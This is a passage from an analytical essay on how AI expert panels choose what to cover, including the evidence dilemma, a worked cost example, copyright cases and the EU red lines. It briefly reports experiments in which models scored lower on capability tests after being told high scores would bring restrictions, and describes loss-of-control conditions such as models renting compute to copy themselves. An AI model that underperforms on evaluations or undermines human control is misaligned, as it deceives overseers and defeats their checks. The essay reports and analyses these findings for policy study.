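The main reply to the sceptics is the "evidence dilemma", as Bengio called it in 2025. AI advances quickly and unpredictably, so governments often have to decide before much evidence exists. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared or too late to act. Bengio's example of a sudden risk is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

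Neither edition of the safety report concludes from this that governments should act early. The 2026 edition adds that early measures can do harm or become entrenched even if they do not work. The 2025 edition mentions two approaches that may ease the dilemma. A company or government can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both approaches make most sense to someone who thinks a sudden leap is possible, which counts against the council's view that the right policies are nearly the same either way.

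In 2026 Bengio and colleagues also used the dilemma to set the report's scope. They focused on emerging risks, those at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". They therefore treated thin evidence as a reason to cover a subject, which is the opposite of the sceptics' rule.

Evidence can be thin because it is hard to collect, which is one point in favour of the new rule. Companies keep much of what they know private, and tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A test that finds no danger is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

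Thin evidence alone cannot settle whether a panel should include a risk, because the evidence for imaginary risks is thin too. The panel also needs a way to tell neglected risks from imaginary ones. Bengio and colleagues did this for loss of control by dividing it into conditions that researchers can study separately: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

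They then reported what researchers had found about each condition by late 2025. The length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves. The writers judged that current systems lacked the required abilities, noted that experts disagreed about future systems, and described the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

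### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting for proof is the better choice. Suppose that a certain kind of AI disaster has a 1% chance each year and would cost $1 trillion. A safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves that chance. Conclusive evidence about the risk will arrive in ten years, and until then the government must pay for the safeguard or do without it.

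If the government waits, the chance of a disaster during the decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Multiplying by the loss gives an expected loss of about $96 billion. If it acts, the yearly chance falls to 0.5% and the ten-year chance to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. The expected loss is then $49 billion, and the safeguard adds $20 billion, for a total of $69 billion. Acting now is about $27 billion cheaper. But nine times out of ten, no disaster would have happened even without the safeguard, and voters will think the government wasted $20 billion.

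Changing a single assumption can reverse the result. The figures below are expected costs over ten years, in billions of dollars, and count at most one disaster.

| Assumption changed | Acting now | Waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 96 | Acting |
| The yearly chance is 0.1% | 25 | 10 | Waiting |
| The disaster would cost $300 billion | 35 | 29 | Waiting |
| The safeguard has only a one-in-three chance of working | 100 | 96 | Waiting |
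| The safeguard also costs $5 billion a year in lost benefits from AI | 119 | 96 | Waiting |

The last row is close to the AI100 panel's worry that fear would slow a useful technology. The row above it is the safety report's warning about ineffective measures.

Whether to wait also depends on when proof will arrive and whether the government can get its money back. Suppose instead that the safeguard is a single, unrecoverable payment of $20 billion, and that the 1% is the average of two equally likely cases, a 2% yearly risk and no risk at all. If proof will come within a year, waiting adds about $5 billion to the expected loss but saves an expected $10 billion, because there is an even chance that the government never has to spend the $20 billion. Waiting is then better. If proof will take ten years, waiting adds about $44 billion to the expected loss for the same expected saving, so it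 is better to pay now.

So sceptics have a good case for waiting if proof will come soon and before the harm does, but not if the first clear proof would be the disaster itself.

Floridi objects to this reasoning because, on the principle of better safe than sorry, people should always carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. The calculation does not support such precautions as long as the loss is finite. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the $20 billion safeguard would prevent an expected loss of about $5 million, and no sensible government would buy it. But if we treat human extinction as an infinite loss, any chance above zero justifies any expense, which is a good reason not to settle the question of extinction by multiplication alone.

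When people can put a figure on a loss, the dispute is about its probability. In the original example, the two choices cost the same if the yearly chance of the loss is about 0.4%. Nobody has measured the probability of loss of control, and experts' guesses fall on both sides of any such threshold. A panel cannot remove that uncertainty, but it can tell officials which observations would raise or lower the estimate.

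A panel can also justify covering a risk with much less evidence than a government needs to justify a law. Covering the risk takes up some pages and may hurt the panel's credibility, while the safeguard in the example costs billions.

### Whether the panels applied the standard evenly

If "too little evidence" is a rule about evidence, it should apply to every forecast in a report, including the reassuring ones.

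The National Science and Technology Council noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were "rarely better than coin-flips". Yet in the covering letter, the council's chair and a colleague called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next twenty years. The report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, only four years after that period ends. The council rightly called such predictions highly uncertain, but then sided with a "consensus" of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote there gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now.

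The council was less cautious about commercial forecasts. It repeated an industry association's prediction that drones could add more than $82 billion and 100,000 jobs to the US economy in ten years.

AI100's first panel made bolder predictions. Besides the end of traffic jams, it expected self-driving transport to be commonplace "soon", with city-dwellers owning fewer cars and living further from work. It also predicted that police and border agencies would rely heavily on AI by 2030. The overview gives no probabilities for most of these predictions.

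Experimental self-driving cars were already on the roads in 2016, whereas nobody had a prototype of a superintelligence. That difference justifies giving transport a chapter and superintelligence a paragraph. But it does not justify the panel's claim that superintelligence is not "probably even possible", because a claim that nobody can build something needs evidence as well.

The AAAI panel was inconsistent in how it treated computer viruses and loss of control. It discussed whether criminals or hostile governments would use AI to make viruses that learn about their victims. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attempts, but the panel still wanted defensive research "in advance of evidence". This is the early-action side of the evidence dilemma, sixteen years before Bengio's report. For loss of control, the panel also recommended some research, but coupled it with a plan to reassure the public.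 It had some grounds for treating the two risks differently, since viruses already existed and it was easy to describe how learning would make them worse.

Floridi lists famous predictions that failed, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, and then makes some of his own. To his credit, he gave one of them a deadline. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program passed a well-known version of the Turing test by July 2018, and none did. His larger claim, that machines will have no intelligence for "any realistically foreseeable future", has no date by which it could be checked.

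If the standard had been applied evenly, every one of these texts would have listed an evidence gap, with a note of what would change the writers' minds. The council came closest, with its list of milestones. One was a single method that could handle applications that had each needed a separate method. Another was a system that could use what it learned from translating English into Spanish to translate other languages or write Russian poetry. By January 2025 Bengio was describing single models that translated between several languages, wrote short programs and scored highly on university entrance exams. Officials who had kept the 2016 list up to date would then have had good reason to reconsider "very unlikely".

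## The case for a narrower report

A panel can think a topic important, have plenty of evidence about it, and still leave it out to do the rest properly. It has limited pages, time and specialists, and someone who can judge a claim about pathogens usually can't judge one about copyright law. Covering a topic that another body is already assessing also duplicates work.

The International AI Safety Report has taken this argument further than any other series. Even before the report's first full edition, Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. At the time, the UN was moving towards a report of its own.

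### Leaving out the benefits

In the 2025 edition, Bengio called the benefits of general-purpose AI "vast" but put them out of scope. The team concentrated on the risks because he thought people could enjoy the benefits fully only by managing the risks. He accepted that good policy has to consider both. The 2026 edition includes a short paragraph on the benefits in its executive summary.

Governments constantly hear what AI can do for them from the companies that sell it. That is a fair reason for an independent panel to spend its time on risks, but also a reason to have such a panel check the companies' claims.

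The omission causes the most trouble for officials who face the evidence dilemma. In the previous section's example, $5 billion a year in lost benefits was enough to make waiting cheaper than acting. An official could use the safety report to estimate the harm, but would need another source to estimate the lost benefits.

Benefits and risks can also be hard to separate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers both, describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor designed to give hints did 127% better. On a later test of what they had learned, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse, while the hints largely prevented this decline. A report on risks could fairly include the later test and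 leave out the practice scores, but a school choosing software needs both results.

### What the second edition dropped

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to emerging risks. They noted in a footnote that the 2025 edition had also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". That list is incomplete, because they also dropped the chapters on market concentration and on the global divide in AI research and development, but kept the one on labour markets. The number of chapters on particular risks fell from thirteen to eight, including a new one on human autonomy.

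In the foreword, Bengio justified the narrower scope by saying that the team had consulted extensively, that rigorous analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel's. The team also cited the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley, which emphasised frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control. But the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the broader scope just as well.

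The decision seems to have been the team's own. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gave the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Those rules covered only the 2024 interim report and the 2025 edition, but the writing team had full discretion in 2026 too, and Bengio wrote that "we have narrowed the scope". He did not say whom the team had consulted or whether anyone had objected, so outsiders can't tell whether the people consulted suggested the narrower scope or only approved it.

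The 2026 edition dropped the chapters on bias and privacy, and uncertainty about those harms does not explain why. In 2025 Bengio had listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, along with scams, sexual imagery made without consent, and unreliability. The 2026 edition kept chapters covering the last three, and even noted that the evidence of harm from AI-generated media was now robust. A better explanation is that its writers expected someone else to cover bias and privacy.

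That was a gamble, because planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025 and the UN General Assembly did not create its panel until late August. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the new edition to 3 February, a month before the UN panel first met. The gamble was reasonable because states had agreed in 2024 to set up a panel with a broad remit, but nobody could yet know which topics it would choose.

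The surviving topics may not have received better treatment, either. The main text became about a third shorter, and the chapters that stayed did not generally grow. Biological and chemical risks went from about nine pages to seven, and loss of control from ten to eight, though the comparison is rough because the two editions have different page designs. The clearest improvement was in the treatment of the future. The 2026 edition includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Dropping other chapters may have freed the time for these additions.

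### Where the four topics went

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came out five months later. It is much shorter than either edition of the safety report and covers far more subjects, so nobody could expect it to replace whole chapters. The table shows how the panel handled each topic in the footnote.

| Topic | Length of chapter in 2025 safety report | Coverage by the UN panel | UN panel's conclusion |
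|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | About 8 pages | Recurs in several sections | AI already excludes and discriminates against many people |
| Privacy | About 5 pages | Recurs in several sections | Data collection for AI is a "formidable challenge" to the right to privacy |
| Environment | About 11 pages | One key point and an entry among the evidence gaps | Impacts are growing, but standard measurements are lacking |
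| Copyright | About 5 pages | Two passing mentions | None |

Bias was the best-covered topic. The UN panel treats discrimination as a human rights issue and goes into most detail on language. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". But the panel doesn't discuss how making a model less biased can make it less accurate or less private, a problem Bengio raised in 2025. A regulator would need to know this when deciding what to require of developers.

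On privacy, the two reports mostly covered different risks. Bengio focused mainly on models that leak personal details from their training data or from conversations, and on people who use AI to infer sensitive facts about someone. He reported that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations. The UN panel wrote mainly about governments and businesses using AI to watch whole populations, and about companion chatbots that collect intimate confessions. It mentioned leaks only briefly, noting that they are hard to test for. Its more alarming conclusion therefore does not mean the evidence on leaks has changed.

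The environment got much less space. The UN panel lists rising energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, pressure on critical minerals and electronic waste, and warns that growing use of AI may cancel out efficiency gains. It gives no figures for these effects, partly because, as it says, nobody measures them in a standard way. The panel has promised a separate brief on AI and the environment, so it may only have postponed fuller coverage.

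The panel took up very little of the copyright question. It mentions "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" as one thing that attracts private investment, and asks how copyright and other law will adapt to models that change weekly. It does not list copyright among its evidence gaps or planned briefs. It does note that AI summaries of the news may hurt journalism's finances, which was one of the arguments in the old copyright chapter.

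The handover worked better for market concentration and the global divide, the two subjects the footnote did not name. The UN panel devotes whole sections to them and reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

Narrowing the safety report also did little to prevent duplication. The UN panel discusses cyberattacks, loss of control and deception by models too, often citing the 2026 safety report. Neither project covers copyright. Bengio, who chairs one project and co-chairs the other, is unusually well placed to fix this.

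### Copyright after the first edition

When the 2025 edition appeared, the law on training AI with copyrighted work was unsettled. Bengio reported that American courts were still considering the question in cases such as the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The main defence in the United States is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The EU, Japan, Israel and Singapore had their own exceptions.

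The chapter separated three legal questions: whether a company may collect the material, whether it may train a model on it, and whether the model's output infringes. It also warned that developers who fear lawsuits disclose less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study a model's safety.

American judges began to answer within weeks. In February 2025 a judge ruled that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw. In June two judges in California ruled for AI companies. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, but he said such copying would often be illegal.

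Anthropic then agreed in September 2025 to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The court gave final approval in July 2026. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the ruling against ROSS but distinguished its search tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The newspapers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

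The 2025 chapter holds up well against these events. Alsup's ruling depended on the difference between obtaining books and training on them, and an official who had read the chapter would have understood why a company could win on training and still owe a large sum. The 2026 report dropped the topic in the year with the most news about it, although it covered evidence published before December 2025 and so could have included the June rulings and the settlement.

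Copyright meets the first two conditions of the test for a decisive omission. It led to major rulings and a very large payment, and Bengio's team had described the pending litigation. The third is doubtful. American judges decide cases on the parties' evidence and would have ruled the same way whatever a safety panel wrote. Legislators in countries that had not settled their rules might have used an updated chapter, but they could also get advice from copyright lawyers and their own copyright offices.

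The loss for safety research is harder to make up elsewhere. A company that might owe thousands of dollars for each book has even more reason to keep quiet about its training data, and that affects how well outsiders can examine the models the narrower report covers. Copyright lawyers have little reason to study that effect. The writers could have kept one page on it and still cut the other four.

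### "Policy-relevant" but not prescriptive

Neither edition of the safety report recommends policies, and the UN panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This rule comes from climate assessment. The principles that govern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" but allow them to assess facts that bear on particular policies. The UK government said that bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the safety report's guiding principles.

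The case for leaving out recommendations is that they mix evidence with values. Scientists can estimate how much a safety test would delay a useful medical product, but they have no special authority to decide how long a delay is acceptable. Scientists may also lose the trust of governments that dislike their recommendations.

An obvious objection is that the rule excludes the conclusions readers most need. A minister who has read fifty pages on safeguards will want to know which to require first. The experts who wrote those pages are among the best placed to answer, and if they don't, lobbyists will answer instead.

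The IPCC gets around this by making its advice conditional. Governments agreed in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. In 2018 the IPCC reported that, on pathways with little or no overshoot of that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. This showed governments that intended to keep the agreement what they had to do, without telling them to do it. AI panels can't easily copy this approach because governments have not agreed on a comparable target, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone make a weapon.

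They can still rule out policies that are technically infeasible. In 2025 Bengio told policymakers that requiring robust watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-made content) on the output of open-weight models was infeasible, because nobody knew how to make marks that users could not remove. Such a finding is about as useful as a recommendation, and it depends only on facts about the technology.

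The UN panel does not strictly follow the rule. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, warns that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses, and calls a UN-based forum for dialogue "one promising option". These are effectively recommendations. If the panel made them openly, it would at least have to compare each one with the alternatives and explain its choice.

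Dropping the rule would probably help less than the objection suggests. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Without such measurements, the panel could not rank the instruments with much confidence even if it were free to recommend one.

### Cut-off dates

Every report has to leave out the most recent evidence because reviewers need a fixed text to check. The 2025 safety report had a cut-off of 5 December 2024, so the chair's note had to cover later developments.

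On one test of abstract reasoning, Bengio wrote, OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". It did so well partly because it used more computing power on each problem, which is expensive. But in January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Bengio took as evidence that researchers were lowering the cost.

The note handled this about as well as was possible in one page. Bengio explained that the results might affect the report's findings on cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, and that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects. The team also added footnotes to some of the affected claims, referring readers to the note. The main text had already described the technique as promising, so readers mainly missed the strength of the new evidence. Still, an official who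 went straight to a chapter on one risk could easily have missed the warning.

The larger problem was how much changed in the year that followed. In October the team published a short supplement on capabilities and their implications for risk, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Bengio wrote in the foreword that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The best models had gone from solving about 40% of the problems in a standard set of real software tasks in late 2024 to more than 60%. In an article published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed that models trained to reason step by step had gone from a recent development to "background infrastructure" since January. A second update, on risk management, followed on 25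 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

The updates are a good argument for a narrower report, because a team can write and review a short document on a few topics much faster than a full edition. But they don't bring readers up to date on any other topic. None of the first update's five highlights concerned copyright, although by then judges had ruled in three important cases and Anthropic had agreed to its settlement.

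Even with updates, the next edition, published on 3 February 2026, was out of date almost at once. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models within minutes of each other, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records. OpenAI described its model as the first that had been "instrumental in creating itself".

A panel can't prevent this, but it can tell readers when it stopped reading. The 2025 safety report gives the exact day, and the 2026 edition gives the month. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises only "the best available evidence at the time of publication", so readers have to infer from its charts and references that the evidence runs to about spring 2026.

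## The case that exclusions serve whoever sets them

Critics of expert panels say the people who set a report's scope leave out topics that would hurt their own interests. The UN panel is an easy example, because the governments that kept military AI out of its scope also run the armies that use the technology.

Motive alone proves little, since those governments may also have had good reasons. A critic also needs to know who asked for the exclusion and whether people with no stake in it wanted it too. Panels rarely leave such evidence. The EU's High-Level Expert Group did, because it published a draft halfway through its work and several members later spoke publicly about their disagreements.

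### Who sat on the EU group

The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then policy recommendations for governments. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described its make-up in slides for the European Parliament as 23 people from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. He noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers.

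*No red lines*, an investigation by Klöver and Fanta that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch published in English, lists Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the companies. Including lobbying associations, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. The three extra people must come from one of Metzinger's other categories, which suggests that "civil society" included some business lobbyists.

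Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group. She said the software company SAP in effect had three representatives in it. One of SAP's AI experts was a member, and so was the head of DigitalEurope, a lobby association that represents SAP. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Yet the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

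Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, defended its membership in an article written in her own name, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She argued that because the guidelines were voluntary, the group needed people from the companies that would carry them out. She added that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others.

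That is a good answer to complaints about what the group put in, but not to complaints about what it took out, because consensus rules favour determined objectors. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats and would have been hard to outvote if united.

Smuha also pointed out that any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and that nobody did. Metzinger signed, but he attacked the guidelines in the press as soon as they came out. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. A member who thinks a flawed text is still better than any other has a reason to sign it, so the lack of dissents does not show that members were content.

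### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Early in the work, the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and, according to Klöver and Fanta, came back with restricted areas that included these four:

- research on autonomous weapons
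- the scoring of citizens, as in China
- automated identification of people by face recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are

Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

The group had softened the heading before the public saw the text. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, already calls the relevant section "Critical concerns raised by AI". In a note at the top, the group acknowledges that members could not agree how far the listed areas raised concerns, and asks the public for views. The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy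 AI* (2019), but it began too late to have prompted the new heading.

The draft covers all four areas, though some of its wording is mild for things that nobody should ever do. On weapons, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned of an uncontrollable arms race and backed the European Parliament's call for a binding legal position, but it also noted that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. On scoring, it objected to public authorities making general judgements of people's "moral personality", but for narrower schemes it asked only for openness and, ideally, a chance to opt out.

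The final version of April 2019 kept the four areas but made them less prominent. In December they were part of the first chapter, which set out the values that AI must respect. In April they came at the very end, where Smuha describes them as examples of concerns, listed after examples of the opportunities AI offers. Because the group deleted a prohibition but kept the topics, an official who read the guidelines would still have learned that citizen scoring was a worry, but not that some members thought nobody should do it.

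Metzinger overstated the problem when he complained that the final text contained no non-negotiable principles. Smuha quotes a passage stating that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off against other goals. The guidelines add that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no acceptable trade-off exists. But this leaves each company to judge whether its own product violates human dignity, which is much more open to dispute than whether the product is an autonomous weapon.

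The evidence that industry was responsible includes matching accounts from Metzinger and Pachl, who came from different parts of the group but were both on the losing side. Another member, Gry Hasselbalch of the Danish organisation DataEthics, wrote in *A human centric approach to AI* that the public had heard a very simplified story of industry against civil society, when each side had competing interests of its own. She thought the group had struck a balance. Bergmann, one of the two people who drew up the red lines, worked for a company, which also complicates the story.

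Industry members probably led the push, because they had the clearest motive. DigitalEurope's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which both sold face recognition software, and Airbus makes military aircraft, although Klöver and Fanta do not report what position its representative took. Companies also had a more respectable reason to object. The draft promised organisations a way to formally endorse the guidelines, and a company might fairly hesitate to endorse absolute bans that no parliament had debated.

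### The section on long-term risks

The second deletion is harder to blame on industry. The December section ended with a part on "potential longer-term concerns", marked in its own note as highly controversial among the members. Its three examples were AI systems with conscious experience, systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The group called these speculative and said their probability might be very low but the harm could be very high, so it wanted money spent on reducing the uncertainty.

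The worries in its footnotes were more specific. Artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering, and a self-improving system might drift from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

Klöver and Fanta report that this section disappeared completely, leaving a footnote saying that some members list superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks but that "many others consider this unrealistic". "Completely" is slightly exaggerated, because the main text keeps a short passage about long-term concerns in general, without examples, to which the footnote is attached. This fits Smuha's account that most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing but disagreed bitterly about whether general AI was one of them. They argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines.

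The people who reportedly forced this change were academics. Klöver and Fanta write that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, but they do not name their source. Smuha supports the general picture, writing that on the most controversial points the divisions "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Her examples are general AI and a proposed principle that AI should do good. She does not mention the red lines, so her remark is little evidence about the first deletion.

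Commercial interest is an unconvincing explanation here, even though Floridi had agreed to sit on an ethics board at Google. He had been arguing in print for years that superintelligence was a distraction, so he didn't need to get the idea from Google. Dignum was not trying to protect companies from regulation either. She co-founded ALLAI, whose *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists the bans and limits that the group proposed less than three months after the guidelines.

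Academics have other interests, however. The December draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project Floridi and Dignum had both worked on, and the two may have feared that a section on conscious machines would make the document look silly. Metzinger had interests too, since consciousness is one of his main research subjects. All three wanted the guidelines to reflect what they took seriously, and sponsors hire experts to do that.

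Different people made the two deletions, probably with different motives. A critic who knew only the members' employers might have predicted the first deletion, but not the second.

### Ethics washing

Critics' complaint about red lines was part of a larger one about "ethics washing". Wagner (2018) had used the term before the guidelines came out. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* argues that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. Metzinger's slides defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace binding rules.

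His best-known example was the Technical University of Munich, which had accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found a centre for AI ethics. Times Higher Education reported his view that the university had damaged its reputation. In the same report, Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that, whatever a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome".

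It is also reasonable to judge the EU ethics guidelines by their outcome. If companies hoped the guidelines would replace a law, they failed, because the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. It is harder to say whether they gained time. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the pause lasted only a few months, and the group delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019. Preparing and negotiating the Act took most of the next five years.

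Smuha also thought the criticism was misdirected. The Commission had told the group to write non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. The Commission had also asked the group for advice on regulation, and had never promised to hold off legislating in the meantime. She conceded that parts of the December draft blurred the difference between ethics and law. The group responded by setting up a small legal task force, which made obeying the law a separate condition for trustworthy AI.

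The term "ethics washing" has since become a problem for ethicists. van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, notes that some academics now want to replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against treating a complaint about ethics washing as a complaint about ethics. Metzinger never wanted to replace ethics, and called for an eighth of the EU's AI investment to go to research, teaching and public debate on AI ethics. The group itself proposed 720 professorships in the subject. Philosophers would benefit from such spending, so anyone who thinks a software company's views on regulation reflect its interests has the same reason to suspect a philosopher's views on funding for ethics.

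### What became of the four red lines

On 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines, the group presented the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which contained 33 proposals. This time the group called for bans. Its members spoke out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, according to Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues*. They also wanted AI systems to disclose that they are not human when dealing with people, Inside Privacy reported.

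Access Now, a digital rights organisation, complained that the overriding aim was still to get as much AI into use as possible. But it welcomed the proposed ban on mass scoring, and noted that the group had asked the Commission for stronger limits on biometrics and specific criteria for "red lines", a phrase that was now back in use.

These were the same 52 people, and Klöver and Fanta report that Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility with Pachl for drafting the proposals. This counts against the view that industry would not tolerate any firm prohibition. The most likely explanation is that the guidelines were written for companies and the recommendations for governments. Many of the practices condemned in the recommendations were ones that governments were most likely to engage in, so a ban on scoring citizens, for example, would cost a European software company very little.

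The table shows how the AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the world's first legal framework on AI, treats each of the four areas.

| Proposed red line | Group's recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Ban on mass-scale scoring | Prohibited if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identification by face recognition | No mass surveillance; stronger limits on biometrics | Partly prohibited, with exceptions for the police |
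| AI that conceals what it is | Duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
| Autonomous weapons | Opposition to lethal weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military use |

Scoring came closest to becoming a red line. Article 5 of the Act prohibits it for companies as well as public bodies, which goes further than the December draft, which focused mainly on public authorities. The ban took effect in February 2025.

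The same article bans only some uses of face recognition. Nobody may build a database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The police may not identify people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Most other remote identification is legal but counts as high-risk, so its suppliers and users must, for example, keep records and ensure human oversight.

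The concern about concealed AI became a disclosure requirement. Article 50 requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Little was lost in this case, because the December draft had recommended much the same thing.

Autonomous weapons stayed out of the Act, which does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, national security remains each member state's responsibility, and international law is a better framework for regulating weapons. The subject had already been dropped by February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, asked whether the arms industry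 had intervened. They gave no evidence that it had, and the limits on the EU's powers over defence are enough to explain the omission.

The biggest gaps in the final law favour governments, whose ministers had to approve it. The Act does not cover military uses and gives the police exceptions. This fits the critics' general claim that scope follows the interests of those who set it, although Metzinger and Pachl accused a different group of benefiting in 2019.

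Lawmakers have since revised the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament approved in mid-June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement describes the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the package delays some duties and reduces the burden on smaller organisations. The changes do not satisfy those who think the law demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought itself time.

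The package also added a red line that was not among the four. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has covered systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, according to EUbusiness's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps comes into force* (2026). In 2018 the group had written that its list was incomplete and might be shortened or updated. That is a fair argument against treating any list of red lines as final, but it doesn't show that there should be no list.

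Dropping the term probably changed little. The guidelines were voluntary, the same group asked for bans within three months, and two of the four areas ended up at least partly prohibited. The main drawback was that, until February 2025, a company that wanted to know what it should never build could find a list of concerns in the guidelines but no clear answer.

### Omission by definition

A panel can also leave something out by how it defines its subject, which is harder to spot than a missing chapter. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) accuses the UN panel of defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who build it.

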